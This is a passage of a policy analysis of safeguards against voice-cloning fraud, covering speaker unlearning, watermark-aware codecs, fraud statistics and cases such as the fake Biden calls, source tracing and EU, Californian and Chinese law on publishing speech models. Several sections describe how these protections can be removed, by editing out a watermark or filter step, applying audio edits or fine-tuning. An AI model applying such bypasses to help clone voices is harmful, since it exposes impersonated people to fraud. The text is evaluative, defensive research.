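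They also measured how closely each clone resembled any other person on the list. With 100 names, the closest match averaged at least 0.91 in every version, above the verification network's default threshold of 0.86 for treating two recordings as the same speaker. The team treats this as a leak of protected identities, but the evidence is weak. When they replaced each forgotten speaker's clip with one from a person not on the list, the closest match still averaged 0.94. The scores may be high mostly because, in a group of 100 people, this network can usually find someone who sounds similar.

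If forgetting a speaker also makes the model worse at copying people who sound like them, a very long list of forgotten speakers would fail many people who had never asked for protection, just as a long blocklist would. Kim and colleagues raise this concern too, but in their test with 10 names, sounding like a forgotten speaker made almost no difference to how well the model copied someone.

There are also practical reasons to keep the list short. Kim and colleagues' method needs recordings of each person, which averaged 20 minutes each for their 10 speakers. The F5-TTS test took 430 hours on two graphics processors, so the same equipment could complete only about 20 rounds of unlearning a year. Each round could cover several people, but every developer would have to run its own.

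For an open model, the list of voices to unlearn has to be complete by the day of release, because a later round of unlearning can't reach copies that people have already downloaded. Unlearning would also do nothing if the developer had already published the original weights. Like a blocklist, it therefore works better for famous people, whose names a developer knows in advance, than for a student who first hears about the model after someone has cloned her voice.

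For famous people, unlearning has one advantage over a blocklist shipped with the model. The protection is in the weights, so the developer doesn't need to publish a file of the protected voices.

### A codec that treats marked clips as silence

*Defending Unauthorized Voice Cloning with Watermark-Aware Codecs* (Zhao, Meng and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) describes another approach, which can protect any number of people without a list. Speakers add an inaudible AudioSeal watermark to their recordings before posting them, and a model with the protection does not clone voices from marked recordings.

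Users could delete a rule in the inference code that stops the program when it finds a mark, so Zhao and colleagues trained the refusal into the codec instead. A codec normally learns to rebuild whatever recording it receives. Half of the training recordings carried the mark, and this codec learned to turn those into silence while still rebuilding the unmarked half. The team also trained it on edited recordings, such as compressed or noisy ones, so that it would still recognise the mark after common changes.

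They then trained VALL-E, a cloning model, to work with this codec. When a user supplies a marked clip, the codec passes on tokens that mostly represent silence, so the model receives much less information about the voice.

| | Ordinary codec, unmarked clip | New codec, unmarked clip | New codec, marked clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 14% | 15% | 51% |
| Similarity to the speaker | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
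| Listeners' rating out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.64 | 1.27 |

The new codec barely affected clones from unmarked clips, while marked clips produced speech that was often unintelligible. Even so, a similarity of 0.74 suggests that some of the speaker's voice still came through. The word error rate with the ordinary codec was 14%, compared with 2% to 3% in the unlearning studies, so it is unclear how well the method would work with a stronger model.

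Zhao and colleagues also tried leaving the codec unchanged and training the speech model to reject watermarked clips. The model still cloned them almost as well as unmarked ones, probably because the codec had discarded the watermark before the model could learn from it.

Across unedited audio and 14 kinds of edits, the new codec distinguished marked from unmarked clips 89% of the time, compared with 95% for AudioSeal's own detector. It never rejected an unmarked clip in these tests. Three edits reduced its accuracy to between 50% and 60% (guessing would score 50%). Two of them damaged the audio so badly that even unmarked clips produced poor clones, but the third left the clip usable, so someone could use it to get round the protection.

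The main drawback is that speakers have to mark their recordings. A film studio could do this for everything it releases from now on, but older recordings would remain unprotected. If someone has posted 200 videos and marks 198 of them, a fraudster can use either of the other two. A fraudster could also phone the person and record the answer. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, the codec doesn't detect other kinds of watermark, so speakers and developers would have to agree on one.

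### Does the protection survive fine-tuning?

Open-weight models need protection that still works after people retrain them, and these studies provide little evidence that their methods do. The main experiments by Kim and colleagues end once the model has forgotten the speakers. Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave attempts to recover forgotten voices to future work.

Zhao and colleagues discuss a related attack, in which someone adapts the speech model to a codec that accepts marked clips. They argue that this would take a lot of data and computing power because their codec's tokens differ so much from an ordinary codec's, but they didn't try the attack. Their published comparison also doesn't directly support the argument, because it shows that their codec produces different tokens for marked and unmarked clips, not that its tokens for unmarked clips differ from an ordinary codec's.

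The protection may be fragile. Retraining quickly undid the defences that researchers built into text models. A speech model trained to forget 10 people's voices can still clone everyone else's, so retraining only has to remove a narrow exception. Someone could do this by accident while training the model on a new language.

Developers could test whether the forgetting lasts by fine-tuning a model that was trained to forget certain speakers, first on ordinary speech and then, in a separate run, on recordings of those speakers, and measuring how quickly it regains the ability to clone their voices. Even a 10,000-step test would be short compared with the 145,000 steps that Kim and colleagues used to make VoiceBox forget 10 people.

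## What does the record of voice fraud show?

How much these safeguards matter depends on how often people use cloned voices for fraud and where they get the software. Official statistics provide only a rough estimate of how often this fraud happens. The source of the software is harder to determine because investigators have rarely established which program made a fake voice.

### The FBI's first figures on AI

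The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) collects reports of online crime from the public. In 2025 it received just over a million complaints, with total losses of $20.9 billion. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* was the first with a section on AI, which covers 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total) and $893 million in losses (4.3%).

The table lists the types of crime most relevant to impersonation. The last column shows the AI-related share of victims' total losses to each type.

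| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all AI-related losses | AI-related share of losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Confidence and romance scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Distress scams (part of the row above) | — | Over $5 million | 0.6% | — |
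| Employment fraud | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.3% | 2.4% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 100% | 4.3% |

These figures cover every kind of AI, and the FBI gives no total for voice cloning. Under investment fraud, it describes scammers who use chatbots to run thousands of conversations at once and who fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. A complaint about a fake trading platform that merely advertised an AI trading robot would probably count too, because the FBI's definition covers any complaint that refers to AI. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, includes AI-written emails and cloned voices.

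Only the distress figure is specifically about cloning. In these scams, a caller imitates a relative in trouble and asks for money. The $5 million is about 0.02% of all losses reported to IC3, and the FBI doesn't make clear whether the figure covers every distress scam or only those in which the victim mentioned AI. IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, so it might count some similar crimes, such as fake kidnappings, as extortion. Adding all the AI-related extortion, most of which probably has nothing to do with voices, would bring the total to only about $8 million.

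The FBI's figures for its 26 crime types also don't add up to its AI-related totals. They account for 13,496 complaints and $799 million, leaving 8,868 complaints and $95 million unexplained. Even if the whole $95 million came from distress scams, which is very unlikely, those scams would make up 11% of AI-related losses instead of 0.6%, and most of the recorded losses would still come from investment fraud.

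### Missed clones and human impostors

Victims who don't suspect that a voice was synthetic have no reason to mention AI, so the FBI's AI figures leave out their complaints. The FBI acknowledged that these figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling".

One of the FBI's arguments for an undercount is weak. Investment fraud cost victims more than $8 billion, of which they linked only $632 million to AI, and the FBI takes this as evidence that many don't realise how much AI is involved. But the rest could equally have been lost to scams that didn't use AI.

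Survey evidence is more persuasive. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) cites an estimate by Gallup and the Stop Scams Alliance that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. That is more than three times the losses reported to the FBI's IC3, though the two don't cover exactly the same crimes. Of the scams in the survey, 12% involved AI or a deepfake. If each victim had suffered one scam, that would be about 1.8 million people, or 80 times the number of AI-related complaints to the FBI.

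However, the survey relies on what victims believe, and they can also mistake a human impostor for AI. Someone who has read about voice cloning may do this after hearing a stranger sob on a bad line. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), 22 people judged 10- to 15-second openings of scam calls and did worse than chance at telling AI voices from human ones. The study was small and used ordinary synthetic voices, not clones. Human impostors don't need to be very good mimics, since Tang and Groh's listeners sometimes took two different speakers for the same person.

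The two errors can make the count too high or too low, depending on how many calls used clones. In an invented example, 1,000 people report distress calls. Half of those who heard a clone mention AI, and so do 10% of those who heard a human impostor. If 100 of the calls used clones, the count would be 140 (50 correct and 90 mistaken), which is too high even though it misses half the clones. If 300 calls used clones, the count would be 220 (150 correct and 70 mistaken), which is too low. The $893 million is therefore not strictly a minimum. It is probably too low for AI-related fraud as a whole, because so many victims never complain to the FBI, but nobody can say with confidence that the distress figure is too low as a share of complaints.

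Seth (2026), in *When your voice is no longer proof*, reports that India has no separate national figure for voice cloning, although its government recorded 2.8 million cyber-fraud complaints in 2025, with losses of 225 billion rupees (roughly $2.6 billion).

### Seven cases

Individual cases give a better idea of how people use cloned voices, but they are not a representative sample, because reporters cover large losses and famous victims more than failed calls to ordinary people. A dash in the table means the cited accounts don't give that detail.

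| Case | Date | Loss or effect | Evidence that AI was involved | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, New Hampshire | January 2024 | 9,581 calls urging people not to vote in the primary | Analysis of the audio and the maker's admission | ElevenLabs (hosted) |
| Engineering firm Arup, Hong Kong | 2024 | HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) | Hong Kong police | — |
| TikTok and YouTube videos about the US election | 2024 | Spread false stories | Expert analysis of the audio | — |
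| Fake executives and lawyers | 2024 to 2026 | About $129 million, according to prosecutors | US indictment, not yet tested in court | — |
| Fake kidnapping, Martinez, California | May 2026 | $5,400 | The mother recognised the voice | — |
| Fake hospital emergency, Kolkata | Reported August 2026 | 95,990 rupees (about $1,000) | The victim recognised the voice | — |
| Impersonated sheriff, United States | Reported October 2026 | — | Police statement | — |

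In the Martinez case, a man phoned a mother, told her that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter, and played what sounded like the daughter crying and apologising. He kept the mother on the phone for five hours while she wired money to Mexico from several places. The daughter had been at work all day. Arshad presents this as voice cloning, and it may well have been, but the evidence is that the mother recognised her daughter's voice in a short burst of panicked speech. Panicked speech is also about the easiest kind for a human to fake, because nobody expects a terrified person to sound normal.

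The Kolkata caller posed as an acquaintance of a 67-year-old man and said that a relative was in hospital and needed money. Having to explain this would have made it harder to imitate the voice unaided. The man paid in less than an hour, then contacted the real acquaintance, who had never called. Seth mentions no recording or technical analysis, so the evidence in this case also rests on the victim's recognition of the voice.

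Distress scams can make a lot of money without any proven use of AI. WBHM's *Dozens of Canadians are charged for scamming American grandparents* reports alleged losses of $21 million. It says authorities warn that some such scammers clone relatives' voices, but it doesn't report an allegation that these defendants did. The scam predates voice cloning, though a clone may make it more convincing and perhaps lets it work on people who would otherwise have hung up.

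### Frauds against companies

Companies lose much larger sums, and their cases tend to involve video as well as voice. A finance worker at Arup suspected that a payment request was a phishing attempt, but he put his doubts aside after a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. A cloned voice was evidently part of the deception, but it is impossible to tell how much it contributed.

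In the largest and least settled case, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment on 5 November 2026 against three men whom police had arrested in Spain and the United Kingdom over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that the group imitated the voices or images of chief executives and lawyers at major firms on calls, and persuaded employees to wire about $129 million. The group often targeted accounting departments, according to SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026). The Justice Department's announcement attributes the imitations to "super intelligence" and doesn't name any software. The men are presumed innocent, and the United States is still seeking their extradition.

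If the allegations are true, they suggest that the FBI's count misses a lot of fraud against companies. The scheme allegedly took $129 million over three years, an average of $43 million a year, which is more than the $30.3 million that IC3 recorded for all AI-related business email compromise in 2025. Some of the victims may have been outside the United States, gone directly to the police or not mentioned AI in their reports, which would have kept their losses out of IC3's AI figures.

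### Officials and elections

*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) describes scammers who copied a specific sheriff. Sheriffs are convenient targets for cloning because many give interviews and post public announcements, and few people know them well enough to notice small errors. The FBI warned in May and December 2025 of messages from people posing as senior US officials. But most people who impersonate officials don't appear to need AI. Victims reported losing $798 million to this kind of fraud in 2025 and mentioned AI in connection with less than 1% of those losses.

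Harm to elections is harder to measure because nobody loses money. *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (Tuquero, 2024) reports that the fact-checking site PolitiFact found TikTok and YouTube accounts spreading false stories about the 2024 US election with audio that experts judged to be synthetic. An anonymous preset voice might work as well as a clone for these videos, so withholding an audio encoder might not have prevented them.

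The fake Biden calls are the best-documented case because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, investigated them. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the calls from emails, payment records and an interview with Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned them. On 20 January 2024, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. A little over an hour later, Kramer had two versions in Biden's voice, for which he paid $150. The magician told NBC News that the work had taken less than 20 minutes and cost him $1.

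By 7:12 on Sunday evening, a company Kramer hired had placed 9,581 calls. For the caller ID, he chose a number with a New Hampshire area code because he thought people were more likely to answer a local call. The number belonged to someone connected with a campaign supporting Biden in the primary. The FCC fined him $6 million, or about $626 per call, for the false caller ID. No one knows how many people stayed home because of the calls.

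### How investigators traced the Biden calls

Investigators had to determine who was behind the calls and, separately, which program had made the voice. They answered the first question through the telephone network. An industry group that traces illegal calls identified the phone company where some of these calls had started. That company named its customer, the customer named the firm that had sent the calls through the customer's equipment, and that firm's client was Kramer. Each step relied on business records, and none required knowing how Kramer had obtained the voice.

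ElevenLabs traced and suspended the account that made the audio, but Murphy and colleagues could not establish whether the company had given the customer's payment details to the authorities. As evidence of which tool was used, the FCC's order cites Pindrop's analysis and the magician's statement to NBC News, not information from ElevenLabs. A hosted service's records can be very useful to investigators, but the best-known case doesn't show that they were essential. If the magician had used a downloaded model, the phone records would still have led to Kramer.

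Tracing calls works less well for the typical family emergency scam. Kramer placed thousands of calls in one evening through American companies that answered subpoenas. A fraudster who makes one call through a foreign internet phone service is harder to trace, and local police have less reason to spend weeks on a loss of $5,400. In such cases, the voice-cloning service's records might be the best lead.

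### Matching a voice to a program

The second question took much more technical work to answer. Pindrop removed background noise and silence from the recording, split it into 155 quarter-second segments, and compared them with samples from more than 100 TTS systems. Pindrop reported many signs of synthesis in phrases Biden had probably never said, such as an instruction to press two, but few in "What a bunch of malarkey."

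NBC New York reported that the firm found a 99% likelihood that the voice came from ElevenLabs "or a TTS (Text To Speech) system using similar components", a more cautious conclusion than most headlines gave. The qualification matters more now than in 2024 because open models often share parts. ZONOS2 uses a speaker encoder from Qwen3-TTS, and BanglaBox has the same waveform generator as Chatterbox. A method that recognises a component could therefore identify the wrong model.

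Free tools did much worse. Tuquero tried four on the New Hampshire attorney general's office's copy of the call. ElevenLabs' own classifier failed to recognise the audio, a second tool rated the voice "likely human", and a third returned only an error message. The fourth, from the University at Buffalo, gave a 69.7% chance that the voice was synthetic but didn't identify the program. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support forum said its classifier needed the original file, which may be one reason it failed. Victims of phone fraud almost never have that file.

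Researchers call this task source tracing. They usually train a classifier on clips from a list of known systems, then use it to identify which of those systems a new clip most resembles. *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026) reports 99.76% accuracy when every clip came from a system on the list. With its threshold set to accept 95% of clips from known systems, the method mistook about 2% of clips from unfamiliar systems for known ones. These results are excellent, but an investigator with a noisy phone recording should expect lower accuracy.

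The list of known systems is a bigger limitation, since anyone can publish a new model or fine-tune an old one. *Audio Deepfake Verification* (2025) notes that most existing methods can only label a new or altered system "unknown" until someone retrains them. It proposes comparing two clips to see whether the same system made both, much as speaker verification compares two voices. Police could use this to link a series of frauds even if they had never heard of the software.

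Audio from an open model can be as easy to recognise as audio from a hosted one. Researchers can generate as many samples as they want from a downloaded model for comparison, and Chatterbox's watermark would identify it if the user had left the mark in. But investigators who match a clip to a hosted service can ask the company which customer made it, while a match to an open model hardly narrows the list of suspects, because almost anyone could have downloaded it. If the clip was made on a website that runs the open model for its customers, one of the site's accounts would lead to the culprit, but the audio wouldn't show which site it was.

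### Two readings of the same record

Only one case in the table has a named tool, which is a hosted service. No one has traced any of the frauds in the table to an open-weight model. The closest thing to public evidence of such misuse is Microsoft's withdrawal of VibeVoice, and the company didn't say what people had done with it.

One reading is that hosted services cause much of the known harm and that concern about open weights distracts from it. Hosted tools are cheap and easy to use, and several have asked customers to do little more than tick a box. A criminal who can clone a voice in a browser for $1 doesn't need to install software and find a suitable graphics processor. ElevenLabs was so widely used in early 2024 that Siwei Lyu, a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, told Murphy and colleagues that its classifier was one of the first he tried on suspicious audio.

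The other reading is that fraudsters use open models often, but investigators rarely find out because no provider can recognise the audio or look up the customer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 frauds involve cloned voices, half from hosted services and half from downloaded models. If investigators identify the tool in 5% of the hosted cases but only 0.5% of the others, they would identify about 25 hosted cases and two or three open ones, so hosted services would seem responsible for about 90% of the fraud. Even if hosted services had made only 200 of the 1,000 clones, they would account for about 70% of the identified cases.

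The second reading also has a weakness, because it fits whatever investigators find. Finding several open models would support the idea that criminals use them, and finding none supports the idea that they are hard to trace. The reading therefore needs independent support, and so far it is only plausible. Careful criminals have good reasons to avoid a service that keeps records, but many of the criminals in the documented cases were careless.

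There is only one identified case, so nobody knows how the harm divides between hosted services and open models. In that case, a hosted service was enough to imitate a president, so removing every open model from the internet wouldn't end voice fraud. The case is weak evidence about open models today because it happened in January 2024, before any of the ten models compared earlier was released. A person who wanted a convincing clone then had much better reasons to pay for one than they would now.

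### Evidence that could decide between them

| Evidence | If hosted services do most of the harm | If open models do most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Suspects' computers and payment records | Subscriptions to cloning services | Downloaded weights and inference code |
| Scripts of known frauds, checked against providers' logs | Many matches | Few matches |
| A random sample of recorded scam calls | Most clones resemble hosted systems | Most resemble open models |
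| Fraud after hosted services tighten their checks | A lasting fall | Little change |

Seized computers would provide the most direct evidence of which software fraudsters use. If the $129 million case goes to trial, prosecutors may have to explain how the defendants produced the voices and images. One trial wouldn't settle the question, but police could record the software they find in every voice fraud investigation and publish the totals, as the FBI does for types of ransomware. People who get caught may still differ from those who don't, and a careful suspect could delete an open model.

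Providers' logs could help identify the source of a cloned voice even without an arrest. Police with a recording of a fraudulent call could ask the major hosted services whether a customer had generated those words. The Biden script would have been easy to find this way. If no large provider had a match, an open model would become more likely, though the culprit might have used a small foreign service or one that deletes its logs. In January 2024, ElevenLabs' chief executive told Murphy and colleagues that 99% of the uses it saw were positive, and the company reported generating more than 100 years of audio in the previous 12 months. If the other 1% of uses produced 1% of the audio, that would be more than a year of speech.

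A random sample of scam calls would avoid the bias towards famous cases. Phone companies or banks could record suspicious calls, where the law allows it, and have several laboratories independently trace each voice to the system that produced it. The laboratories would first need to test their methods on phone recordings of voices from known hosted and open systems, including fine-tuned ones. Otherwise, a method that recognised hosted voices more easily would recreate the bias the sample was meant to remove.

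The last row of the table needs the most care to interpret. Suppose the large hosted services all introduced strict consent checks and fraud hardly changed. Criminals might have been using open models all along, or they might have switched to them after the checks began. Tracing which models produced the voices before and after the checks would distinguish these cases. Switching matters as much as current use to a developer deciding whether to publish a cloning model, because it would mean that open models limit how much fraud any hosted service can prevent by checking its customers.

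## What does the law ask of people who publish speech models?

Defrauding someone with a cloned voice is already a crime, whatever software made the voice. Newer laws add duties for the people who supply the software, most commonly to mark synthetic audio so that others can recognise it. The European Union, California and China all have such a rule. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for finished products and online services, so the rules fit poorly when a developer publishes weights for other people to run.

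### Europe's duty to mark synthetic speech

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as AI-generated. A provider is anyone who develops a system and offers it in the EU under their own name, even for free.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list realistic speech in a specific person's voice among the outputs that need a mark. The provider must also give people who may hear the audio a way to check it, so a secret watermark is not enough. The guidelines exempt customised voices that let people with disabilities communicate, as long as the software only conveys what the person wants to say. A patient who has lost his speech could therefore use an unmarked clone of his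 own voice.

The marking has to be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other providers' tools, as far as technically feasible. Robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks. Providers may consider cost and don't have to use experimental methods. But feasibility doesn't depend on a provider's own skills or resources, so a small team isn't exempt because it doesn't know how to add a watermark.

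The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave providers four more months for systems they had put on the market before that date. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms that newer systems got no such delay. The duty has applied to all systems since 2 December, but nobody has to go back and mark audio generated before August.

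The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. When the Commission approved the text on 20 July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every official language, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The Commission's page for the guidelines, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers the translations.

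### When does a download count as a system?

Article 2(12) of the EU AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from much of the Act, but not from Article 50. A developer therefore can't avoid the duty to mark synthetic audio by choosing an open licence.

However, a developer may avoid Article 50's marking requirement by publishing a model without a user interface or other added components. The article applies to AI systems, and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds such components. The European Commission accordingly says that Article 50 does not cover people who publish open-source models or tools that are not systems in themselves. It encourages them to build in marking where this is proportionate and feasible, but doesn't require it.

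A speech release that contains only weights is probably just a model. ZONOS2 comes with a server and a web page where the user types a sentence, so it looks much more like a system. Chatterbox is harder to classify, because its package generates finished audio but the user has to write a few lines of code. A public demonstration page is a system even if the weights behind it are not, so a team might have to mark audio from its demonstration but not audio from the version people download.

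The guidelines don't resolve the middle cases. They exempt components that do not constitute an AI system "in part or in whole". Read literally, "in part" could bring almost any model back under the duty, since a model is part of every system built on it. That would make the exemption nearly meaningless, so a court would probably interpret the exemption more broadly.

The distinction makes sense if a company builds an app on the model. That company becomes the provider of a system and has to mark its output, and it may use the model developer's watermark to do so. No such company is involved when a fraudster runs the weights at home. Some lawyers might argue that he becomes a provider himself by assembling a system for his own use, but that is unlikely to make him add a watermark.

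This legal distinction also creates a bad incentive. A developer might avoid the duty by removing a simple web page from a release, even though a user with modest skills could write a replacement in an afternoon.

Providers outside the EU must comply with the Act if they offer a system there or if people use the system's output there. However, the European Commission says that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the Act if they never offered the system there. A developer who posts a system on a worldwide download site and advertises its French and German voices would struggle to argue that use in the EU was unforeseeable.

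### What the code of practice adds

The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026 to help providers comply. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), audio usually needs both a digitally signed statement in the file's metadata and an inaudible watermark. Providers must offer a detector, generally free of charge, and make watermark detection work across different companies' tools by 2 February 2027.

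Chatterbox's watermark and free detector would cover part of this. The signed metadata would add little protection against phone fraud, because a phone line transmits the sound without the file's metadata.

JD Supra's *EU AI Act* reports that the code's first draft suggested encoding marks in the weights of open-weight models during training, to make compliance easier for people who build on those models. The draft also recommended terms of service that forbid users to remove the marks. The milder July guidelines only encourage marking at the model level. Model developers may sign the code's section for providers, but the European Commission acknowledges that the legal duty falls only on system providers.

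In-weights marks for speech still appear mostly in research papers, and some noticeably reduce sound quality. A provider could therefore argue that they are too experimental for the law to require. That argument will weaken if a method such as THRIVE proves durable in a published model.

Signatories to the code can rely on its measures to show that they comply, because the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is adequate. Those who don't sign have to prove that their own methods work. The amending regulation states that such codes do not grant a presumption of compliance, although WSGR Data Advisor describes the benefit of signing as one. A signatory whose watermark fails could still face enforcement.

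### A ban that may require refusals

The July amendment also bans offering an AI system that generates realistic audio, images or video of an identifiable person "engaged in sexually explicit activities" without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

The rule applies to a system made for this purpose. It also applies if a system can produce such output without significant technical modification, the output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. The European Union lists refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and cleaning the training data as possible precautions. Open-source systems are not exempt.

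A general cloning system might fall under the second test, because anyone can give it a clip of a colleague and an explicit script. It is less clear whether a cloned voice that only reads such a script depicts the person as engaged in sexual activity. If it does, a provider with no text filter could be offering a banned system. Conventional TTS models rarely refuse anything, so this could be the first European rule to require speech developers to make their models refuse some requests, as text developers already do.

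The rule is difficult to apply to open code. Suppose a developer adds a filter and a user deletes it by editing one line. A court would have to decide whether that edit is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the filter protects the developer from liability even though it barely slows the user down. If it isn't, the developer would have to build a safeguard into the weights or leave out voice cloning. Under the regulation, corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a provider released the system, and the text explicitly mentions open-source releases. This suggests some leniency, but mainly about what a provider must do after someone bypasses the safeguard.

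### Why large text models have duties that speech models lack

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models themselves. Providers must publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. They must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, unless the model is open-source and poses no systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

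The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat the lower computing threshold, 10²³ training operations, as only a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, provided it can generate text, speech, images or video. ZONOS2, one of the larger open speech models, probably falls well below that threshold. A text model with 100 billion active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens at six operations per parameter per token, would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 90 times the lower threshold and just under 10²⁵, above which the Act presumes systemic risk.

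Some speech models could cross the lower threshold because they started as text models. Voxtral's backbone has 3.4 billion parameters, so it would take about 4.9 trillion tokens of training to reach 10²³ operations, and some text models of that size have been trained on more. To count as general-purpose, a model must also be able to perform a wide range of tasks. The 2025 guidelines give the example of a model trained only to transcribe speech, which would not qualify even if its training used 10²⁴ operations. A model that only reads text aloud would probably be too narrow for the same reason.

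Speech developers therefore escape most model-level duties in Europe, but this explains only part of the difference in safeguards. Many open text models also fall below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and developers began refusal training long before these rules existed. The systemic-risk rules also may not do much about voice fraud, which causes many small losses instead of one catastrophe. However, the European Commission says that model-level marking may be part of how providers of systemic-risk models reduce risk, so developers of the largest text and multimodal models could face pressure to add marking that developers of small voice-cloning models do not.

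### California's million-user threshold and its rule for download sites

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), passed in 2024, covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the act's start from January to 2 August 2026.

A covered provider must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system generates. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and version, the time of creation and the individual piece of content, as far as is feasible and reasonable. It should be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. The provider must also give users the option of adding a visible or audible label and give the public a free detection tool. The law is stricter on speech models than on text models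 in this respect, because text needs no hidden disclosure.

Few open speech models are likely to have a million monthly users. Even Voxtral's reported monthly downloads were less than a tenth of that. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one person may download a model several times and another may build a website that serves thousands. The law doesn't specify how to count people who run a copy at home, and the developer usually couldn't count them.

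Anyone who licenses a covered system to others must also require them by contract to preserve its ability to add the disclosure, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has removed it. The MIT licence, which Chatterbox uses, gives the licensor no such power, so a popular developer might have to choose a more restrictive licence. Public lawyers, including the state's attorney general, can seek $5,000 per violation from a covered provider. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day breach could cost $150,000.

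AB 853 also added a rule for sites that let Californians download the source code or weights of generative AI systems. From 1 January 2027, these sites may not knowingly offer a system that doesn't place the disclosures the act requires in its output. The rule is unusual because it applies to companies that neither made the model nor run it.

It is unclear how far the rule reaches. The act requires disclosures only from providers with more than a million users, so a hosting site could argue that it need only check those providers' systems. On a broader reading, the site must not knowingly offer any generative system that lacks the disclosures, however few people use it. ZONOS2 and many other speech models would then be at risk. Even Chatterbox might fall short, because its free watermark shows only that the audio is synthetic, not who made it or when.

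### China's labels

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, together with a mandatory technical standard. They require online services to label AI-generated content in two ways. Audio must include a spoken notice or a distinctive sound at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in the middle. The file's metadata must also state that the content is synthetic and give the provider's name or code and an identifier. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them.

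A user can ask for a file without the audible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Social media platforms must check the metadata of what people post and warn the public about synthetic content. App stores must ask developers about their labels.

These rules apply to services offered to the public in China. They clearly cover a cloning website run by Alibaba or ByteDance, but it is less clear whether they cover either company when it only publishes weights. However, no person or organisation, whether or not they run a service, may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide the labels, or supply others with tools for doing so. Someone who published a version of a model with its labelling step removed could be in breach if prosecutors could show malice.

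Chinese regulations in force since 2023 also address consent. A service that lets people edit or imitate voices must prompt its users to tell the person whose voice it is and get their separate agreement. The service does not have to check that the person agreed.

### When can a voice's owner sue the toolmaker?

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, including imitations that listeners can readily identify as that person's. Most such laws target whoever uses the voice, but this one also allows lawsuits against anyone who makes available a tool whose "primary purpose or function" is producing a person's voice or likeness without authorisation.

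A website that offered only unauthorised clones of country singers would fit that description well. A general cloning model fits it much less well, because its developer can point to uses such as audiobooks, dubbing and preserving patients' own voices. The plaintiff would reply that the software copies any voice without checking whether its owner agreed. Much could depend on the marketing, and a launch page that advertised unauthorised celebrity clones would help the plaintiff.

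The NO FAKES Act, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a national right over digital copies of a person's voice and appearance. This version would make people liable for distributing a product or service designed primarily to make unauthorised replicas of specific people. That test is narrower than Tennessee's and would probably exclude most general models. The bill would also require online services to take down unauthorised replicas after a valid notice. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

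Neither law requires a watermark or consent check in advance. Both let the speaker sue after the harm is done, and a developer has to guess which precautions would persuade a judge.

### A team in Paris, a host in America and a user in Brazil

Suppose a five-person company in Paris publishes a voice-cloning model on an American hosting site in November 2026. The download is under the Apache licence and contains the weights, the inference code and a small web interface. The code adds a watermark by default, and the company has published a detector for it. A user in Brazil deletes the watermark step and generates unmarked speech.

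The team has probably released an AI system, so it had to comply with Article 50 from the first day. The watermark and detector help, but an authority might ask why the team didn't also add signed metadata, as the code of practice recommends. Since December, a new ban has also required the team to take reasonable precautions against sexual audio of real people. If the team had published only the weights, it would probably have had neither duty, because Article 50 and the ban both apply to systems.

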